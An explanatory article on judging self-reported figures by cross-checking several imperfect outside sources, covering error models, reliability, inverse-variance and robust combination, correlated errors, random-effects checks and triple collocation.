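# Checking reported figures against several imperfect sources when none is authoritative

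## What can be checked when no source is authoritative

Many of the numbers by which the public judges an organisation come from the organisation itself. A manufacturer publishes its emissions, a state declares its nuclear material, an AI developer announces how many people use its product, and nobody outside can count these directly. Outsiders usually have other evidence, such as a survey, a satellite image, a supplier's records or a measurement of a related quantity, but each has its own errors and none settles the matter. Cross-checking means comparing the published number with several of these sources, and the sources with one another, to judge how far to believe the number. Its methods come from metrology (the science of measurement), psychological testing, remote sensing, medicine and other fields with the same problem.

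The reported figure is the number that the party under scrutiny publishes. The true value is the quantity that figure is meant to represent, which no outsider can observe directly. A source is any measurement, estimate, survey, record or model output that gives information about the true value. A proxy is a source that measures something else that tends to move with the true value, as electricity use moves with computing power.

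In a hypothetical case, a company reports that it used 100 units of some resource last year, and three outsiders estimate the same quantity by different methods. One works back from the company's electricity use and gets 80, another adds up suppliers' delivery records and gets 90, and the third surveys the company's customers and gets 85. We can't tell from these estimates alone whether the company overstated its use by about 15 units or reported it accurately and all three methods missed part of what they were meant to count.

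### A true value that nobody can know

Metrologists have argued for decades about how to treat a true value that measurement can never establish. Their common reference is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (3rd edition, OIML, 2012), prepared by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. Its introduction describes two approaches without preferring either. In the Error Approach, there is a single true value, and the aim of measurement is to get as close to it as possible. In the Uncertainty Approach, measurement justifies only an interval of reasonable values. Under both approaches, the true value cannot be known. According to the vocabulary's entry for *true quantity value*, this is because the model behind a measurement may be wrong and someone may have made a mistake in carrying it out.

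*French on London and Bauer, and QBism* (2025) recounts an argument against the notion of a true value. An observer has only instrument readings and can compare them only with other readings, so critics held that the notion had no operational meaning. *What is Physics For?* (2026) points out that the traditional notion of error, the difference between a measured value and a true one, makes sense only if a definite true value exists independently of the measurement. This older view is hard to give up when checking a reported figure, because a claim of 100 units can be false only if there is some fact about how many units the company used.

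Under the Uncertainty Approach, the finite detail in any definition sets a minimum below which no measurement can reduce the uncertainty, as OIML's introduction notes. For example, a reported figure may depend on whether a company "used" a unit that stood idle, or one that a contractor ran on its behalf. If the answers could defensibly give 94, 100 or 106, no source can narrow that range until somebody tightens the definition, and an outsider who arrives at 95 has not found an error.

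Error and uncertainty are also different. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) defines error as the measured value minus the true value, which observers usually cannot calculate because they don't know the true value. Uncertainty describes how large that error might be, though its definition is not quite settled. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two working groups failed to agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, so the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) kept the old one. That draft, which went out for a vote in April 2026, defines error using reference values and treats true values as one kind of reference value.

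### The basic error model

Most of the methods for comparing sources start from one equation:

source = a + b × true value + random error

The offset, a, is the amount the source adds or subtracts regardless of the true value. The scale, b, is how much the source's figure changes when the true value changes by one unit. Suppose the analyst who works from electricity use counts the power for the company's offices as if it went into the resource, which adds an offset of 5, and also assumes that each unit of the resource draws a quarter more power than it does, which gives a scale of 0.8. If the true value is 100, the estimate will average 5 + 80 = 85, and a random error of −5 brings it to the observed 80.

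Offset and scale together produce the systematic error, which is −15 here but can differ between companies. At a true value of 25 the two faults cancel, and below 25 the analyst overstates the figure. *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (2020) uses the same three terms (an additive bias, a multiplicative bias and a random error) for data sets of soil moisture in Austria.

JCGM defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. Its causes may be known or unknown, and it can be corrected only where the error is known. JCGM defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably between repetitions, and metrologists generally assume that it averages zero. If a single estimate has a systematic error of −15 units and a random error with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the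 average) of 10 units, averaging 25 independent repetitions cuts the standard deviation to 2 units but leaves the systematic error at −15. The analyst becomes much more confident in a figure that is still wrong.

An error can be systematic in one set of estimates and random in another. If an analyst uses the same mistaken assumption about one company's power draw every quarter, the error is systematic across those quarters. If the analyst instead makes a separate assumption for each of fifty companies, and the assumptions are too high as often as too low, the errors behave as random error across the fifty.

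### What "moderately correlated with the truth" means

A source that has a correlation of 0.6 with the true value has a reliability of only 0.36. Reliability is the square of the correlation, and it measures the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) that the source and the true value have in common. It is more useful than the correlation, which would usually be described as moderate and makes the source sound better than it is. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* explains that the unsquared correlation is called the reliability index, so it is worth checking which of the two a quoted "reliability" of 0.6 refers to.

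A formula from psychological testing measures how much remains unknown after consulting a source. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) gives the spread of the truth around its best linear prediction as the original spread multiplied by √(1 − reliability). Reliability here is the squared correlation between the source and the truth. If that correlation is 0.6, the multiplier is √0.64, or 0.8, so an outsider who has the source is still left with 80% of the original spread.

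| Correlation with the true value | Reliability | Spread that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 14% |

Merely to halve the spread takes a correlation of about 0.87.

For example, suppose many companies' true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and an estimate with no systematic error has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. Its random error must then have a standard deviation of about 27. If the estimate for one company is 130, the best linear prediction of the true value weights that estimate by its reliability and the group average by the remainder, giving 0.36 × 130 + 0.64 × 100, or about 111. If the true values and errors follow bell curves, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the truth lies between 95 and 127. Without the estimate, the corresponding range would be 80 to 120.

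This pull towards the average reduces error over the group as a whole, but van der Ark and colleagues stress that it increases error for extreme cases. A company whose true value is 160 would on average get a prediction of about 122. If it honestly reports 160, the check will tend to make it look as if it is exaggerating. The organisations that outsiders most want to check are often extreme cases.

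A source's reliability also depends on the set of cases it is used on. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) distinguishes absolute reliability, the size of the noise, from relative reliability, which compares the noise with the differences between cases. If the analyst's random error stays at 27 units, relative reliability rises from 0.36 to 0.90 when the standard deviation across companies is 80 instead of 20, and falls to about 0.03 when it is only 5. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* draws a related distinction for clinicians who read fetal heart traces. Agreement is how close two readings of the same patient are, while reliability is how well the readings tell patients apart.

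A high correlation also does not rule out systematic error. A source that always gives exactly half the true value correlates with it perfectly. The psychologists' term "true score" can hide this, because it means the average a test would give over endless repetitions. For the electricity estimate above, the true score is 85 when the true value is 100.

### Conditional independence

Comparing sources with one another helps only if they do not all make the same mistake. The formal requirement is conditional independence: once the true value is fixed, one source's error gives no information about another's. It is easy to misread this as a demand that the sources be unrelated, which would be absurd. Two good sources must correlate, because both follow the same quantity. If each correlates with the truth at 0.6 and their errors are independent, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6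 = 0.36. It is what is left of each source after subtracting its dependence on the true value that has to be unrelated. (Many calculations need only the weaker condition that the errors be uncorrelated.)

Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, works out what happens when the condition fails. For two equally good measurements of an unchanging quantity, the correlation between them is

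reliability + (error correlation × (1 − reliability))

With a reliability of 0.36 and an error correlation of 0.5, the two measurements correlate at 0.68, so they seem almost twice as reliable as they are. Quite different processes can also produce the same correlation. A correlation of 0.36 could come from two sources of reliability 0.36 with independent errors, or from two sources that carry no information about the truth and whose errors correlate at 0.36. Groh therefore calls the coefficient underidentified.

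Sometimes the way a source was built shows that it depends on the others. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares winds from a stereo satellite method, an established satellite product and weather balloons. A fourth data set, the weather reconstruction ERA5, agrees closely with the balloons, but it was built using both the balloon data and the established satellite winds. The analysis therefore leaves ERA5 out of the error estimates, where its apparent error would have shrunk towards zero. Similarly, if the invented company's electricity analyst and survey analyst both take a conversion factor from one trade report, a mistake in that report shifts their estimates of 80 and 85 in the same direction.

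More often, nobody can be certain that the errors are uncorrelated. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021), a study built around the ocean-current project GlobCurrent, calls uncorrelated errors a "tenuous assumption" and notes that the resulting bias is systematic, so more data will not remove it. It also says that the sources must measure the same true quantity. If the delivery records cover the calendar year and the electricity bills cover the financial year, part of the gap between 90 and 80 comes from the different periods rather than from a mistake by either analyst, but the model can only treat it as error.

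### Three questions

When a reported figure is 100 and the estimates are 80, 90 and 85, people tend to conflate three questions: what the true value is, how good each source is, and whether the reported figure is true. Answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

Suppose a company reports 100 units, and the estimates together put the true value at 85, give or take 15. That is a useful estimate, but 100 is at the edge of the range, so it doesn't settle whether the report is right. Outsiders may also learn that the report is false while knowing very little about the true value. If the company's power connection could not have supported more than 90 units, then 100 is wrong, and the true value could be anything up to 90.

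Knowing how good the sources are does not reveal the true value either. Outsiders who compare sources can learn mostly how large the random errors are. The wind study, for instance, subtracts each system's average before estimating these errors, which removes any constant offset. A source can therefore score very well and still be 15 units low every time. Learning the true value once is also not enough to judge the sources. If inspectors counted exactly 100, the electricity estimate's error of 20 might reflect a lasting fault or chance on that one occasion.

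If the reported figure of 100 is correct, the true value is 100 by definition, but if it is wrong, we cannot infer the correct value from that alone.

### One figure or many

The invented company has reported once, so the basic model has three equations, one for each estimate, and ten unknowns: the true value, three offsets, three scales and three random errors. The true value is not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not fix it to a single value. For example, the reading of 80 fits either a true value of 100 with the faults described earlier or a true value of 80 with no faults.

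Single readings are nevertheless normal in industry, according to OIML's introduction, but they come from calibrated instruments, which have already been compared with a standard. For outsiders, the closest equivalent to calibration is a source's track record. If the delivery-records analyst has estimated forty other companies whose true figures later came out in court or in an audit, the size of those errors indicates how far off the estimate of 90 may be, assuming this company resembles the forty. The size of the errors is safer to carry over than the correlation between estimates and true figures, because the correlation depends on how varied the forty companies were.

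Several methods, including those that estimate source quality from agreement alone, work only when the same kind of figure is reported many times, such as for successive quarters, separate sites or different companies. These methods rely on how closely the sources rise and fall together. The true value must therefore vary, because a constant value gives no way to tell whether the sources track it. Each source's offset and scale must also stay the same from case to case.

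Estimating a correlation between sources also takes many cases. If two sources really correlate at 0.36, twenty independent quarters would give a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.69, so five years of quarterly reports would barely be enough to distinguish a useful pair of sources from a useless one. Quarters are also seldom independent. When a company is growing fast, almost anything connected with it grows too, and two series can correlate strongly just because both are rising.

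Checking correlations over repeated quarters also misses constant errors. If a company adds the same 15 units to its figure every quarter, the correlations don't change. Comparing it with other companies may expose the excess, provided that the others don't inflate their figures by the same amount and that the outsiders' figures are off by similar amounts for each company.

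## Combining sources whose errors are roughly known

Suppose three outsiders estimate how much of a resource another hypothetical company used, and get 100, 120 and 150 units. Based on experience with each method, they estimate that the standard deviations of their errors are 10, 15 and 30 units, respectively. Assume for now that these standard deviations are right, that no source has a systematic error, and that the errors are independent. We leave the company's own reported figure out of the calculation because it is the number we are checking.

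### Weighting by inverse variance

The simple average of the three estimates is 123.3, and its error has a standard deviation of 11.7. That is worse than ignoring two of the sources and using the best one alone. The noisier sources need less weight, and a little calculus shows how much less. With weight w on one source and 1 − w on another, the error variance of the combination is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

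The error variance of the weighted average is smallest when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², so each source's weight must be inversely proportional to its error variance. The same holds for any number of sources, and the error variance is then 1 divided by the sum of the 1/σ² terms.

| Estimate | Standard deviation | 1/σ² | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0100 | 64% |
| 120 | 15 | 0.0044 | 29% |
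| 150 | 30 | 0.0011 | 7% |

The combined estimate is 109.3, with a standard deviation of √(1/0.0156), or 8.0. Even the worst source helps slightly, since without it the standard deviation would be 8.3. The earlier prediction, which adjusted an estimate of 130 to 111, follows the same rule. The group average counts as one more source, with a standard deviation of 20, while the estimate has a standard deviation of 27.

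In an early forecasting paper on this idea, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using each set's past errors to choose the weights. They found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the field to that paper and to work by Reid in 1968 and 1969.

If the errors of two sources correlate at ρ, the best weight on the first becomes

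(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

For the estimates of 100 and 120, this weight is 0.69 when ρ is 0 and 0.86 when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.8, it is 1.24, which gives the other source a weight of −0.24 and puts the combined estimate at 95.3, below both. If the two errors are nearly always in the same direction and the second is usually larger, a second estimate above the first suggests that both are too high. But an analyst would have to be very sure that ρ is 0.8 before publishing this result.

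### When equal weights do better

Forecasters have tried such weights for more than fifty years, but simple averages have consistently been hard to beat, according to a literature review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), *Forecast combinations*. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also describes Bates and Granger's optimal weights as performing poorly in practice. The usual explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights, and the estimates are bad. Elliott (2011) points out in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that this explanation holds only if the gains from perfect weights are small enough for estimation error to outweigh them.

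Suppose all three sources in the example really have a standard deviation of 15, and the stated 10, 15 and 30 are poor guesses. The weighted estimate then has a standard deviation of 10.6, though the analyst claims 8.0, and a simple average would have had 8.7. A compromise is to use weights halfway between the analyst's weights and equal weights. The standard deviation is then 9.1 if the guesses are right and 9.2 if all the sources are equally good. In either case, the compromise is slightly less precise than the better of the two original sets of weights, but more precise than the other.

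Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights give the smallest possible variance if and only if the sum of a source's error variance and its error covariances with all the others is the same for every source. They also tested a method that chooses how far to move towards equal weights, using 13 predictors of US stock returns. At a one-month horizon, it moved nearly all the way and beat both equal and optimised weights. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimised weights did best. For an outsider with three estimates and only a rough idea of their errors, equal weights are a sensible default unless there is good reason to think one source is much better than another. A threefold difference in the standard deviations of their errors, if it is real, is enough to justify unequal weights.

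### The floor set by correlated errors

Averaging several weak sources can produce a useful estimate. Suppose ten sources each correlate at 0.6 with the true value, which is scaled to have a variance of 1 across cases. If each source is the true value plus an error, its correlation with the truth is 1/√(1 + error variance), so its error variance is 1.78. If the errors are independent, averaging the ten sources reduces the error variance to 0.178 and raises the correlation to 0.92. Knowing one source's figure leaves 80% of the original standard deviation in the true value, while knowing the mean of all ten leaves 39%.

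Most of that gain disappears if the errors are correlated. Suppose every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors correlates at ρ. The variance of the sum of k errors consists of k variances, each σ², and k(k − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the mean:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Adding sources shrinks only the last term. When ρ is positive, the error variance stays above ρσ² however many sources there are. If ρ is 0.5, the mean of the same ten sources correlates with the truth at 0.71 instead of 0.92, and the mean of infinitely many would reach only 0.73.

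This floor is easier to understand when the sources share an ingredient. Suppose a hundred analysts use the same conversion factor, whose error shifts every estimate by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 10 units. Each analyst's own work adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 10. Any two analysts' errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the floor is the variance of the shared error. Averaging all hundred estimates leaves an error with a standard deviation of just over 10, about the same as a single analyst would have with an accurate conversion factor.

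### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, put the loss in a memorable form: a set of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". For k equally good sources, the equivalent number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

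and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Ten sources are worth | Most that any number can be worth | Correlation of the mean of ten with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.64 |

The last column assumes, as before, that each source alone correlates with the truth at 0.6. If the sources' errors correlate at only 0.1, which few people would notice, ten sources are only as informative as slightly more than five with independent errors.

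The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the errors, not between the estimates themselves. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, state it for experts whose opinions correlate, which makes the two easy to confuse. The ten sources above correlate with one another at 0.36 even when their errors are independent, and putting 0.36 into the formula would value them at 2.4 independent sources when they are worth ten. The correlation between estimates belongs in a different formula, which Broomell and Budescu take from Hogarth (1978). The correlation of the mean with the truth is

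√k × (average correlation with the truth) / √(1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the estimates)

With 0.6 and 0.36 this gives 0.92 again. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the estimates correlate at 0.68 and the answer is 0.71.

Hogarth's formula can also help in choosing which source to look for next. Suppose an outsider has an estimate with a standard deviation of 10 and can add either a source with a standard deviation of 12, whose error has a correlation of 0.7 with the estimate's error, or an independent source with a standard deviation of 20. With the best weights, adding the correlated source lowers the standard deviation to 9.8, while adding the independent one lowers it to 8.9, even though the independent source is less accurate on its own.

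Some of the best recent measurements of error correlation come from panels of language models, because researchers can put thousands of questions with known answers to many models at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. On the main data set, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

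Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied numerical estimates, which are closer to the problem here. Fifteen models answered 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Thirty answers from one model were as informative as 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be as informative as 1.65. On any single question, a model's answers varied independently around a value that was wrong, too high on some questions and too low on others. The correlation therefore appeared only across questions. Someone checking a single figure would see thirty apparently independent estimates and no sign of their shared error.

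### When nobody knows the correlation

Outsiders often have no basis for choosing ρ. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such estimates as independent leads to overconfidence. In the three-source example, perfectly correlated errors would give the combined estimate of 109.3 a standard deviation of 12.9 instead of 8.0.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann's covariance intersection, published in 1997, is a way of combining estimates without knowing how their errors correlate. Engineers use it in sensor networks, where it can be impractical to track which estimates rest on the same data. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one number, with error variances v₁ and v₂, the combined estimate x and its variance v are

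1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

x = v × (ωx₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/v₂)

The user chooses ω between 0 and 1 to minimize v. Inverse-variance weighting adds 1/v₁ to 1/v₂, whereas covariance intersection averages them, which avoids counting shared information twice. According to *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, the stated error variance is never smaller than the actual one, whatever the unknown correlation.

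For a single number, this guarantee is of little use. An average of 1/v₁ and 1/v₂ cannot exceed the larger of them, so the best choice of ω puts all the weight on the better source. Given 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and 120 with a standard deviation of 15, covariance intersection returns 100 with a standard deviation of 10. No other weights would guarantee a smaller standard deviation, because if the errors may be perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of a weighted average can be as large as wσ₁ + (1 − w)σ₂, which is never less than the smaller of σ₁ and σ₂.

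Covariance intersection is most useful when there are several unknowns. Suppose one source estimates two quantities with standard deviations of 10 and 30, and another with 30 and 10. With ω at one half, the method guarantees a standard deviation of at most about 13.4 for both. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, proved that no other conservative, unbiased linear rule does better, even when each source covers only some of the unknowns. Their proof assumes that the sources are unbiased and the stated variances are large enough, so the guarantee holds when correlations are unknown but not when analysts are overconfident.

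Partial knowledge of the correlation between errors can tighten the bound on the combined error. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) defines a conservative bound as one that holds for every pattern of errors considered possible, so ruling out some patterns can tighten the bound but never loosen it. But in the one-number example, knowing for certain that the correlation is at most 0.5 lowers the guaranteed standard deviation only from 10 to 9.8. A second estimate adds much guaranteed precision only if there is evidence that its error is close to independent of the first estimate's error.

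### When sources disagree by more than their stated errors

The estimates give some evidence about whether the stated errors are too small. The usual check is a chi-squared test (Cochran's Q test), which divides each source's distance from the combined estimate by that source's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. The three sources give 0.86, 0.51 and 1.84, for a total of 3.21. If the errors are independent, follow bell curves and have the stated sizes, the total should average 2, one less than the number of sources. A total of 3.21 or more would then occur by chance about 20% of the time, so the test gives no strong reason to doubt the stated errors.

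The Birge ratio is the square root of the total divided by its expected value, here √(3.21/2) = 1.27. The physicist Raymond Birge proposed multiplying every stated standard deviation by such a factor. The combined estimate stays at 109.3, because the relative weights do not change, but its standard deviation rises from 8.0 to 10.2.

Random-effects models instead account for the disagreement by adding an extra error to each source, with the same standard deviation for all of them, and estimating that standard deviation from the excess scatter. Metrologists call this extra error dark uncertainty, because it shows up only when somebody compares results. The DerSimonian–Laird procedure, the standard calculation in medical research, gives a standard deviation of 12.5 units in the example. Adding the same variance to every source makes the weights more equal, so the weight on the estimate of 100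 falls from 64% to 52%.

| Method | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 123.3 | 11.7 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 109.3 | 8.0 |
| With the Birge ratio | 109.3 | 10.2 |
| Random effects | 113.4 | 11.6 |

Using the Birge ratio means assuming that every analyst understated the error by the same factor. That is hard to believe when the methods are unrelated, and *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) criticises the common scaling factor for this reason. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports simulations in which the random-effects model did well even on data that fitted Birge's assumption, while Birge's approach could be unreliable on data with random effects. The random-effects model therefore looks safer for combining a handful of unrelated estimates of a company's activity.

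Physicists can understate their errors too. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) analysed sixteen measurements of Newton's gravitational constant and found a chi-squared total of 198, where about 15 would be normal. This gives a Birge ratio of 3.6, meaning that the measurements scatter about 3.6 times as widely as their stated errors imply. The constant is still the least precisely known in the standard international adjustment, according to *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026). Two remedies are to multiply every stated error by the Birge ratio or to add the same "dark uncertainty", an allowance for unreported error, to every measurement. Merkatas and colleagues object that both penalise measurements near the consensus as heavily as those far from it. Their own model assigns different amounts of dark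 uncertainty to different measurements, but it needs more data than three estimates can supply.

With few sources, passing the test is weak evidence that they are consistent. If the three sources in the example had an unstated error with a standard deviation of 12.5, a chi-squared test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about 15% of the time. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, therefore advise that when there are only a few results, they should be assumed inconsistent unless there is evidence that they are not. They re-examined measurements of the width of a line on a computer chip. Three methods had given 12.9, 13.4 and 12.6 nanometres, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.2 or 0.3. A random-effects model gave 13.0 ± 0.8, while models that assumed consistency gave uncertainties up to five times smaller.

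None of these remedies detects an error that all the sources share, because such an error adds nothing to the scatter. Sources that influence one another can make the problem worse by reducing the scatter. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let their models debate, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error did not change. Estimates from analysts who have read one another's work may likewise pass a chi-squared test despite a shared error.

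### The median and other robust combinations

A weighted average gives little protection against one source that is badly wrong. If a misplaced decimal point turned the estimate of 150 into 1,500, the inverse-variance estimate would jump from 109 to 206, even though that source has only 7% of the weight. The median would stay at 120. The median stays within the range of the sound estimates as long as fewer than half the sources are wrong, and nobody has to identify the wrong ones.

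When nothing has gone wrong, the median is less precise than the mean. With many equally good sources and bell-shaped errors, it needs about 57% more sources to match the mean's precision. An ordinary median also ignores what the analysts know about the sources' errors. A weighted median uses that knowledge, but with inverse-variance weights the estimate of 100 has more than half the total weight, so the result is 100 whatever the other estimates are, and includes any mistake in that one source.

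Evidence from forecasting does not settle the choice between the mean and the median. Wang and colleagues found studies favouring the mean, studies favouring the median and one that saw no significant difference. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found the median more accurate than the mean in 50.4% of forecasts. The median is always at least as accurate as half of the forecasters, because everyone on the far side of it from the truth is at least as far off. The mean beat a majority of forecasters in only 67% of the forecasts.

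Analysts can also compromise by trimming, which drops the highest and lowest estimates before averaging, or by winsorising, which replaces each with the nearest remaining estimate. Wang and colleagues report that both have performed well when forecasts vary widely. With three sources, however, both methods give the median.

No robust method helps when all the sources share the same error. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that if every source is 15 units too low, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are too. When only some sources share an error, the median can still fall among the wrong estimates. Suppose the true figure is 110, an independent source reports 110, and two analysts who rely on the same faulty trade report give 80 and 85. The median is 85, and the only correct estimate looks like the outlier. Before discarding an estimate because it differs from the others, an outsider should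 find out whether the others agree because they used the same data.

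## Estimating each source's error from the agreement among three

Most methods for combining sources require at least a rough idea of the size of each source's error. Outsiders may not have one, because nobody has compared the sources with the truth. But if the sources all cover the same long list of cases, outsiders can estimate the errors from how closely their figures rise and fall together.

Suppose a company has several hundred sites, and outsiders have three estimates of how much of a resource each site used. Estimate x comes from electricity bills, y from delivery records, and z from satellite images.

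### Why two sources are not enough

With only x and y, there are three statistics to work with: the variance of each source and their covariance. The covariance is the average product of the two sources' deviations from their means, so it is large when they rise and fall together. Suppose the variances of x and y are 2,500 and 625, and the covariance is 600. The standard deviations are then 50 and 25, and the correlation is 0.48.

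The offsets in the basic error model don't affect variances or covariances. Setting the scale of x to 1 still leaves four unknowns: the variance of the true value across sites, the scale of y and the two error variances. The variances of x and y and their covariance give only three statistics, too few to determine all four. At one extreme, x has no random error, y rises by only 0.24 units for each unit of the true value, and y's error has a standard deviation of 22. At the other, y has no random error and x's error has a standard deviation of 44. These two solutions and all those between them fit the data equally well.

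Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012) point out in *Triple collocation* that people comparing two systems often treat one as a perfect reference and attribute all the disagreement to the other. People often make this assumption without noticing.

### Triple collocation

The meteorologist Ad Stoffelen found a way out by adding a third source. Stoffelen (1998), in *Toward the true near-surface wind speed*, called the method triple collocation, where "collocation" means matching measurements by place and time. If the random errors are unrelated to the true value and to one another, two sources can covary only because both follow the true value. With scales b₁, b₂ and b₃, and T for the variance of the true value, the three covariances are

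Cxy = b₁b₂T

Cxz = b₁b₃T

Cyz = b₂b₃T

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives b₁²T, which is the part of x's variance that comes from the true value. The rest of x's variance is error:

error variance of x = Cxx − CxyCxz/Cyz

Exchanging the letters gives the error variances of y and z. As *Summarizing multiple aspects of triple collocation analysis in a single diagram* (2024) explains, the model has seven unknowns and only six equations, so the data cannot determine the scales and T separately. But the error variances depend only on the products b₁²T, b₂²T and b₃²T, which the data can determine.

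Suppose z has a variance of 784, a covariance of 588 with x and a covariance of 392 with y. The part of x's variance that comes from the true value is 600 × 588/392 = 900. That leaves an error variance of 1,600, or a standard deviation of 40.

Dividing 900 by the total variance of 2,500 gives x's reliability, 0.36. This calculation needs only the correlations between the sources:

reliability of x = rxy × rxz / ryz

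*Extended Triple Collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) added this measure to the method and showed that it needs no further assumptions. In the example, the correlations are 0.48 between x and y, 0.42 between x and z, and 0.56 between y and z. The reliability of x is therefore 0.48 × 0.42/0.56 = 0.36, and its correlation with the truth is the square root of that, 0.6.

| Source | Standard deviation of the estimates | Correlation with the truth | Standard deviation of the error |
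|---|---|---|---|
| x (electricity) | 50 | 0.6 | 40 |
| y (deliveries) | 25 | 0.8 | 15 |
| z (images) | 28 | 0.7 | 20 |

Each error is in the source's own units. The sources' correlations with the truth could all be negative, because three sources that all fell when the true value rose would agree with each other just as well. In practice, analysts assume the correlations are positive.

Vogelzang and Stoffelen list five assumptions:

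- A straight line relates each source to the true value over the whole range.
- One source, the reference, has no systematic error.
- Each source's random errors are equally large at low and high values.
- The random errors of different sources are uncorrelated.
- The random errors are uncorrelated with the true value.

The second assumption matters only for calibrating the other sources against the reference, and the reliabilities do not depend on it. The third would probably fail for the company's sites, since an analyst who misjudges power use by 10% makes a bigger mistake at a bigger site. The method would then give an average error variance, which is too large for small sites and too small for large ones. The fourth assumption is the weaker form of conditional independence, and it causes most of the problems with triple collocation.

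### The same idea in other fields

Fifty years before Stoffelen's paper, the statistician Frank Grubbs had published a simpler version for measuring instruments. O'Bryon (1977), in *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability*, describes a US Army computer program based on it. The Army needed the method for destructive tests, where several instruments can record an event but nobody can repeat it. For three instruments, Grubbs's estimate is

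error variance of x = Cxx − Cxy − Cxz + Cyz

The variance of x's error equals the covariance between the differences x − y and x − z. The true value cancels from both differences, and x's error is the only term they share.

Grubbs's method also works with two instruments, where the error variance of x is Cxx − Cxy. Nuclear inspectors use this version to compare their own measurements with an operator's. Two sources are enough here only because Grubbs assumed that every instrument's reading rises by one unit when the true value does, which fixes the missing unknown. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates can be badly off. For x and y in the example, the two-instrument formula gives errors of 44 and 5, when the correct values are 40 and 15. Lombard and Potgieter (2012) report in *Another look at the Grubbs estimators* that the two-instrument version also often needs very large samples to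 give a usable standard error and avoid negative variances.

Physicists who work with atomic clocks face a similar problem, because they can only compare clocks with other clocks. Gray and Allan, in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, proposed a solution in 1974 that became known as the three-cornered hat. If the clocks' errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two clocks is the sum of their error variances. Three clocks give three such sums, and solving them gives

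error variance of x = ½ [Var(x − y) + Var(x − z) − Var(y − z)]

Expanding the brackets turns this into Grubbs's formula. Gray and Allan note that the method is suitable even when the comparison clocks are less stable than the clock under test, provided their fluctuations are independent. In *Three-Cornered Hat versus Allan Covariance*, Vernotte, Calosso and Rubiola describe an equivalent version that uses covariances, with the advantage of rejecting some of the measuring equipment's noise.

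Psychologists use one-factor analysis, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work on mental tests in 1904. It treats the true value as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that analysts infer from the sources that depend on it. A source's "loading" is its correlation with the latent variable. With three sources, the squared loading of source x is rxy × rxz / ryz, as in extended triple collocation. The model extends easily to more sources. Testing whether a single latent variable explains all the correlations requires at least four, because with three the model has as many unknowns as there are correlations.

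| Method | Original use | Scales of the sources | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grubbs estimator | Measuring instruments | Must be equal | Error variances |
| Three-cornered hat | Clocks | Must be equal | Error variances, from differences alone |
| Triple collocation | Ocean winds | May differ | Error variances and relative scales |
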